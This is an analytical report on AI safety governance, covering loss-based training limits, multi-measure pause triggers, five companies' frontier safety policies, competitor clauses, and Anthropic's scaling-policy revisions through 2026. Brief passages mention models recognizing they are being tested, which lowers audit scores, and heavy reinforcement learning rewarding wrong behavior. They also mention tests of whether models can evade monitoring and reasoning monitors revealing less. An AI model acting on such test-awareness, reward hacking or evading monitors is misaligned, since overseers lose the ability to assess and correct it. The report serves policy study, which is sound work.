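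Auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to see whether its predictions quickly improve. Other cases would be harder to judge, because a developer might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or to divide text into tokens differently, and either change could affect the loss.

Even honest developers cannot directly compare their loss figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. If a model gives a word a 10 percent probability, the loss per token is 2.30 when the word is one token but averages 1.15 when it is split into two. Measuring loss per byte of text removes this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build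 a shared test set.

Kaplan's last objection is that the limit could make AI less safe. Developers unable to improve pretraining could apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. If one of the thousands of practice tasks rewards the wrong behavior, heavy training could make the model pursue that reward more strongly.

机器之心 reports Anthropic's evidence from automated audits of four recent models, in which lower scores mean less misbehavior. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could explain its low score. Even if it doesn't, four models from one company are weak evidence about what would happen under a limit.

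However, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning reveals less. Kaplan concedes this but expects the models used as monitors to improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

Larsen and colleagues accept that better reinforcement learning might produce a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models, but they see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject the pretraining limit. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit barred them from using. Progress could then jump if someone stole those methods or a company abandoned the limit. They still support the proposal because it would delay dangerous abilities and give developers a standard to improve.

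### Whether several measures are harder to game

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures. The first is a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index. The second is tests of whether a model can evade its monitoring systems. The third is how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

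Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to game than loss, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about it. This is a good argument for models on sale, but a weaker one for models that a company uses only internally, since no customer sees their scores. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Kaplan's plan therefore needs outside evaluators with access to internal models, which both companies have promised.

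Adding measures can also increase false alarms, depending on how the rule combines them. In the earlier example with imperfect warnings, the trigger missed 20 percent of dangerous models and fired for 20 percent of safe ones. Suppose there are three such measures, whose errors are independent, and a company may have disabled one so that it never fires.

| Rule for pausing | Safe models paused if nobody cheats | Expected loss if nobody cheats | Expected loss if the company disables one measure |
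|---|---|---|---|
| The only measure fires | 20% | 30.4 | 100 |
| At least two of three fire | 10.4% | 17.7 | 40 |
| Any one of three fires | 48.8% | 22.3 | 20.8 |

Requiring two of the three measures to fire before a pause works best when companies are honest, but it does no better than pausing every model once a company has disabled one measure. Pausing when any measure fires is much harder to game, but it stops almost half of all safe models. The expected loss under this any-measure rule falls slightly when a company disables a measure, but only because that measure no longer raises false alarms. If the loss from a pause were 100 instead of 40, the any-measure rule would do worse than a single measure that has not been gamed. A sensible compromise is to let any one measure trigger a light restriction, such as a short wait before internal use, and to require two for a long pause.

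The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently, but a bank's ratios all depend on the same estimate of capital. IndyMac's backdated money could therefore raise several ratios at once, and all of Silicon Valley Bank's ratios left out most of its bond losses. Three AI tests would have the same weakness if a model could recognize all of them as tests.

Even a policy that combines several measures will sometimes need to replace one that has gone stale. To keep a company from using this as an excuse to drop a trigger, the policy could keep the old trigger in force until an outside body accepts the new one. It could also require developers to report training compute, loss and capability scores together for every new model. Outsiders had been overestimating the compute behind Anthropic's models, and these reports would have shown them much sooner that the 10^26 threshold did not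 cover some frontier models.

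## What published AI policies fix and what they defer

A company doesn't need to game a vague trigger. If its policy calls for "appropriate" safeguards, it can usually argue that its existing ones are appropriate. The policies of five large developers contain some firm promises to stop, but mostly let the company decide when a stop begins and what ends it.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

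This response is severe because it rules out building the model as well as selling it. But the companies fixed little else. Each would choose its own tests and thresholds and judge whether the remaining risk was low enough. A company could comply by setting a threshold that no model was likely to reach for years.

The companies agreed to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Later signatories brought the total to twenty. By about the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on devices. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

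### Five policies compared

The next table breaks down five policies by the six parts of a commitment. The policies are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), and the frameworks of xAI (2026) and Amazon. Words in quotation marks are the companies' own.

| Part | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | Amazon (early 2025) | Microsoft (February 2026) | xAI (June 2026) |
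|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | "Early warning evaluations" that the company designs | A fixed first test for hacking; otherwise no fixed set | Benchmarks, red teams and trials with people | General benchmarks at least every six months, then deeper tests | Benchmarks that the company reviews regularly |
| Threshold | Help that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe | "Material uplift" that lets a non-expert "reliably" make a weapon | "Meaningful uplift"; none yet for loss of control or manipulation | Risk is not "acceptable"; no figures |
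| Determination | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Senior leadership | Executive officers "or their delegates" | Nobody named |
| Response | No general release; further development can often continue | No release or, at the top level, no further development | "Will not deploy" | "Will pause development and deployment" | No development, release or use |
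| Release condition | Remaining risk is at "an acceptable level" | Safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated" | "Appropriate safeguards" | Risk is low or medium after safeguards | Risk is "acceptable" |
| Rule for amendment | Review at least once a year | Review at least once a year; each change explained in a public log | Review "at least annually" | Review at least once a year; major changes public within 30 days | Periodic review |

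OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause if required safeguards were missing, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*.

Microsoft makes the firmest promise to stop. If it identifies a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", it will pause development and deployment until safeguards are adequate. Executives or their delegates approve each release, but the pause clause doesn't name anyone to decide whether a risk meets that condition.

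Amazon promises only not to deploy a model that has crossed a threshold. It could keep training the model and using it internally, although it would add security against theft. Google DeepMind likewise requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company, because it believes background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff.

Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for each threshold, but it can go ahead without reaching that level if it judges that its existing security is adequate or that publishing the model's weights would do more good than harm. The recommended level is therefore closer to advice than to a condition.

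xAI covers the most activities, since it will develop, release or use a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". That wording avoids naming who determines it. If the risks are too high, the company lists three things it "may" do, and one of them is to repeat the risk assessment. It also "may" shut down a running system that it finds dangerous.

### Where Meta uses numbers

Meta's test for hacking ability is the closest thing to an automatic trigger in the five policies. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges and allow it ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds at least 75 percent of the time in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and delays the planned deployment until a harder set of tests is finished. The delay follows from the score, so nobody has to make a new decision about whether to wait.

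The harder tests require more judgment. Meta describes the threshold as "reliable and consistent success" and gives examples, such as breaking into a realistic company network without setting off an alarm.

Meta also gives example figures for a release condition. On a test called BioTIER, which includes information that could help someone develop biological weapons, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time. Under standard jailbreaks, the figure is 40 percent, so a model could give unsafe answers to as many as 60 percent of the questions and still pass. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may require more from riskier models. Publishing them still lets outsiders object that 40 percent is too low, which they can't do with a word like "adequate".

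These numbers first appeared in a version of Meta's policy that also softened some of the company's responses. Meta called the new policy "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). According to the policy's change log, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its critical threshold and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at its high threshold.

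Both descriptions are fair. The new thresholds should catch more models, because a model now needs only to be a "material factor" in a catastrophe to count as high risk. The softer response may also matter less than it appears. A model can reach the critical level by posing a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment. Meta can then deploy it only after mitigating that risk, so it would have to stop until it found a way. The old wording made this stop plain, but a reader now has to infer it from two clauses. The policy also states the condition for further development in two ways, as "acceptable levels" of risk in a table and, more strictly, as "moderate or lower" risk in the text.

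The change log at least makes the revision easy to find. Stelling and colleagues had complained that, without such logs, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

### Who makes the decision

Meta names two people who assign a model's risk level, and either of them can approve its deployment. When a model crosses a threshold, Amazon's testers report it to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and lawyers. Senior leaders then make the final decision. These arrangements make it clear whom to hold responsible, but the same managers may want the model launched.

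Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The section allocates responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" without naming any specific position. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the section thin and notes that the policy still relies on internal judgment. But it considers the new version an improvement, partly because Google DeepMind added thresholds for less severe dangers and raised the level of security it recommends.

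### The 2025 assessment

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

The researchers also combined the best score any company received on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". A company that adopted every practice already in use at any of the twelve companies would score 54 percent, three times the median.

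| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Comparing the companies' scores with what a policy combining the best parts of all twelve would earn helps to separate reluctance from ignorance. The gap is widest in governance, where a company can improve without any scientific advance. It could appoint an executive risk officer, for example, but the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for low scores in risk analysis, where even the combined policy would earn only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

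Stelling and colleagues found that companies kept their discretion in two main ways. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. They also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. The researchers concluded that the policies worked better for improving a company's own practice than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

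A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because the researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that the industry is younger than those that supplied the criteria.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all published new versions since then, so some scores are out of date, but the general finding seems to have held up. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, credited five developers with fuller policies but judged that the policies still had "weak teeth". It found that the policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide.

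### How competitor clauses work

Under Meta's first policy, from February 2025, a model's classification could depend on what competitors had released. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta now defines that phrase as being an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome. If a rival had already carelessly released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model would arguably not be essential, and could have dropped out of the critical category with no change in its capabilities.

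Meta has largely removed this problem. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of the ways a model can reach the critical level. Meta also compares its models' hacking abilities with what attackers could do "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so a rival's model does not raise the baseline.

Google DeepMind similarly defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, it may consider whether another public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. In that case, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also treat its security as adequate if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

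Under Microsoft's policy, the company determines a model's risk partly by considering how much help the model gives beyond existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. This comparison is easier to defend than one with a rival's private model, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, while a rival could still withdraw or fix a model that it runs on its own servers.

OpenAI added the best-known competitor clause in April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.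 It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Each company has a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, holding back one more model prevents little harm. Stronger security at one company also helps little, because a thief who wants a model of a certain ability will steal the least protected one. Google DeepMind writes that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field applies them.

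### How mutual reference lowers the standard

A clause that is reasonable for one company can lower everyone's standard if several companies adopt it. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, and a rival called Ashdown both block 95 percent of dangerous requests. Each has a policy that lets it lower its safeguards to match those on any comparable public model. A third company then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 percent.

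| Stage | Third company | Larkfield | Ashdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the careless release | No model | 95% | 95% |
| After both companies use their clauses | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After the third company withdraws its model | No model | 60% | 60% |

The standard does not recover when the careless company leaves, because Larkfield and Ashdown can each point to the other's 60 percent without breaking their own policies.

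Looser wording could start the decline without any third company. If each policy accepted safeguards "similar" to a rival's, and a gap of five percentage points counted as similar, Larkfield could drop to 90 percent, then Ashdown to 85, then Larkfield to 80. Stelling and colleagues warned of this kind of collective weakening because several of the twelve companies measured risk relative to their competitors.

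OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor would limit the damage. If Larkfield and Ashdown both had this condition, they would stop just above 60 percent. They also could not later justify their low safeguards by citing each other's, because two companies cannot each be more protective than the other. This works only if they recheck the conditions after the third company has gone, and OpenAI set no date for doing so. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its adjustment had increased the overall risk, and each of several small adjustments could seem harmless.

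A better clause would let a company lower a safeguard in response to a careless rival only for a limited time, such as 90 days. The company would then have to restore the safeguard unless an outside body confirmed that the rival's model was still available. Measuring risk against a world without AI would also prevent a downward spiral in safeguards, but it would require a company to hold back even when its restraint achieved almost nothing.

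### Deferrals with and without a stop

Google DeepMind says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need. This is a good reason, since safeguards designed for the chatbots of 2023 would not have suited later models.

A deferral does the most damage when the company can proceed without the missing safeguard and has no deadline for delivering it. The next table sorts the promises by these two features.

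| | The company must stop if the safeguard or rule is missing | The company may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A date or event by which it is due | None of the five policies | The Seoul promise to publish a policy; Meta's aim of preparing some safety cases early |
| No due date | Microsoft's pause; Amazon's ban on deployment; limits on release at Google DeepMind and Meta; xAI's limits on development, release and use | Google DeepMind's development of models that could be misused; Microsoft's missing thresholds |

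A promise to stop until a safeguard is in place, with no deadline for building it (lower left of the table), still gives the company a reason to build it, because the company cannot sell the model until then. OpenAI's April 2025 policy contained a strict version of this promise for its highest threshold, Critical. OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for that level, so it promised to halt further development until it had. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also called for a pause when safeguards were missing.

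The strength of such a stop depends on the condition for lifting it. Amazon's leaders could approve "appropriate" safeguards within a week of a model crossing the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the same problem with OpenAI's policy, concluding that it was not much of a commitment because it generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

The promises in the lower right are the weakest. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its list of dangers in February 2026, but it set no thresholds for either and gave no date for setting them. It wrote that it was still researching how to test for the two dangers. Its general promise to pause could still apply if it found a risk it could not mitigate, but without a threshold, an outsider could not tell when that promise applied.

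Meta describes both nuclear weapons and physical machines such as drones as areas for further research. That is probably sensible for nuclear weapons, since Meta argues that the main obstacle to building one is getting the materials, and a model cannot supply those. The argument doesn't apply to drones, which anyone can buy.

### What a due date would add

A stop that begins only when the model is finished comes at the worst time for the company. A due date before training would reveal the delay while the plan is still fairly easy to change.

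Suppose Larkfield plans to start training a model in January and expects it to cross a threshold in June. If its policy only forbids release without safeguards, outsiders might not learn until June that the safeguards are missing. Larkfield could instead promise not to start training unless an outside reviewer approves the safeguards by December 31. Missing that date would delay a model that does not exist yet, so Larkfield's managers would have less reason to stretch the meaning of "approve".

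American banks already face a rule of this kind. An undercapitalized bank can choose how to recover, but regulators treat it more strictly if it misses the deadline for its recovery plan.

Google DeepMind has part of what such a rule would need. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main thresholds to warn that a model may soon cross them. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the danger is and prepares a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. But the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the main threshold.

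Moving the alert threshold would be right if it was originally set too low, but it would also be the easiest choice for a team that was late with its safeguards. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when a model reaches an alert threshold or when the company moves one, so outsiders may be unable to tell which of these reasons was behind a move.

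## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. In 2025 it applied the stronger safeguards the policy called for. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause, which a later threshold would probably have triggered, and in November it determined that it had met a revised form of that threshold.

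### The first versions

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later, but it promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below.

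Some of the early rules were close to automatic. If a model could copy itself and keep running without help, stricter safety standards would apply. The policy also set numerical requirements for testing, such as a test every three months and a sixfold margin between a tested model and the next threshold.

Version 2.0 replaced most of these rules in October 2024. Under the new version, a model able to copy itself would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The interval between tests grew to six months, and general requirements replaced the sixfold margin.

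By then Anthropic had broken several of its own testing rules. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and ran one set that was not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk, which seems fair. But it responded to the late tests and the missing margin partly by loosening the rules.

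Version 2.0 set a stricter burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct levels. It agreed instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

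### The pause clause and the footnote

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could first approve a quicker substitute that gave the same protection. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the missing safeguard was security, delete its weights.

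Anthropic would also monitor any new model during training. If the model became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would "pause training" until it had put that security in place and established that the security was sufficient.

This response was unusually firm for a voluntary policy. Its weak point was that the same two executives judged whether a substitute was good enough. Anthropic also expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

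Version 2.2 also changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all insiders working for a government and all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and these are the employees best placed to steal a model. The standard still covered other employees.

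Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That is plausible, but a single employee who stole the weights and published them could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

Later that month Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky has since written that staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled insiders. The amendment excluded them, which made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the old wording. A rule that amendments never apply to a model already in testing would have removed this doubt.

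### What replaced the pause

By February 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. According to METR, the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and AI could substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

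The higher threshold was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, defined as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one. A model that reached it required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect model weights from governments. Anthropic had not yet specified ASL-4, but it had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

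Version 3.0 removed that requirement two weeks later. Anthropic cited the ambiguous tests, the difficulty of acting alone, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching the higher levels.

Four things took the place of the old commitment:

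- The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic grades its own progress in public, but the goals do not bind it.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.
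- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings.
- Recommendations for the whole industry describe what every developer should be able to show at each threshold. Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

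If the two executives rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. This approval requirement resembles the joint certification that American regulators need to keep a failing bank open. The outside reviewers can criticize a decision but not block it.

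### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic would respond to what its competitors do.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | It delays until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
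| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | It delays until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has "strong evidence" that the safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more | It makes "a significant effort" to match the safeguard, without necessarily delaying |

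Neither promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind. That is probably the most likely situation in a race, and the one where Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do the least good.

The appendix also reverses the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it was unsure. Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is unsure how close its competitors are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Developers keep their strongest models private, so clear evidence that no competitor is close would be very hard to get.

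The first promise still has value, because a company with a clear lead is in the best position to give up some of it for safety. But a competitor can end the delay by catching up, even if nobody's safeguards have improved.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pause commitment. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It also clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

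Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This strengthened the policy somewhat, since the company no longer had the only say. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

Version 3.3, in May, narrowed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under Version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, an expert-backed team with moderate resources. Version 3.3 required that the model be able to replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

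Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. It is stricter than version 3.0 about redactions, because Anthropic must now disclose each one in a public Risk Report. But in version 3.0 Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the rest, so fewer people can check the public version against the full one. Anthropic also made a discretionary promise to "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix does not cover.

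### The charge of a broken promise

Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also concedes that it was easy to think the company was binding itself.

Judged only by the policy's wording, Anthropic did not break a promise, because the policy allowed amendments and Anthropic made this one before determining that any model had crossed the relevant thresholds. GovAI's researchers came to accept most of the change and preferred an open admission to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept.

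Critics have a stronger case when they point to people who relied on the commitment. Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and few readers would have assumed an exception for when rivals went ahead. Employees who joined because of the commitment could not take back the work they had done, nor could legislators take back the credit they had given the company for it.

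On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organizers cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all want Anthropic to restore its old pause commitment.

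Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the October prospectus. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A company in that position has a strong reason to conclude that no pause is needed. A month later, though, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so his reading was slightly too pessimistic.

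### The August 2026 risk report

The threshold for AI research has been the new system's hardest test so far. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

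Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. A year of doubled progress would have to multiply it by 81, as two normal years would.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It judged the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 to be low, and that judgment gave it no reason to pause.

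Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

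METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks were low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it omitted the most important uncertainty. The estimate of 1.97 had a wide margin of error, so the true figure could have been above 2. Even with a precise numerical threshold, deciding whether it had been crossed still required judgment.

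### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR also carried out a broader assessment at Anthropic's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

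METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
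| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. Anthropic's threshold does not require AI to explain the whole increase, so on these figures it is easier to judge whether AI was the cause than whether the pace has doubled.

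The choice of baseline also matters. The policy also requires Anthropic to compare the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year, then rose by 13 after the company bought more computers, and now rise by 20. Progress is twice as fast as in the first period but only about 1.5 times as fast as in the second. The second period is the baseline only if it lasted at least three generations and AI contributed little to it. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its 2025 speedup, and METR thought such factors had probably influenced progress late that year.

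Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's business.

METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

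The redactions matter more because judging progress from released models alone is misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including more of Anthropic's internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

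### The determination of November 10

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and disclosed its own conclusion in amendments to its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
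| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| November 9 | Safety report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

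The last two entries are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. The policy allows this kind of determination because Anthropic meets the threshold if it can "observe or expect" the doubling.

That wording sensibly addresses the problem of lagging indicators. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind that progress is finished, just as a bank's bad loans appear in its accounts months after they go bad. A trigger based on forecasts can take effect before the dangerous model exists.

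But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of the redactions. If Anthropic had decided in November that it did not expect a doubling, outsiders would have had just as little evidence for checking that forecast.

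Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy's timetable, the next Risk Report could have come as late as February 2027. Anthropic probably disclosed the determination when it did because leaving an important fact out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

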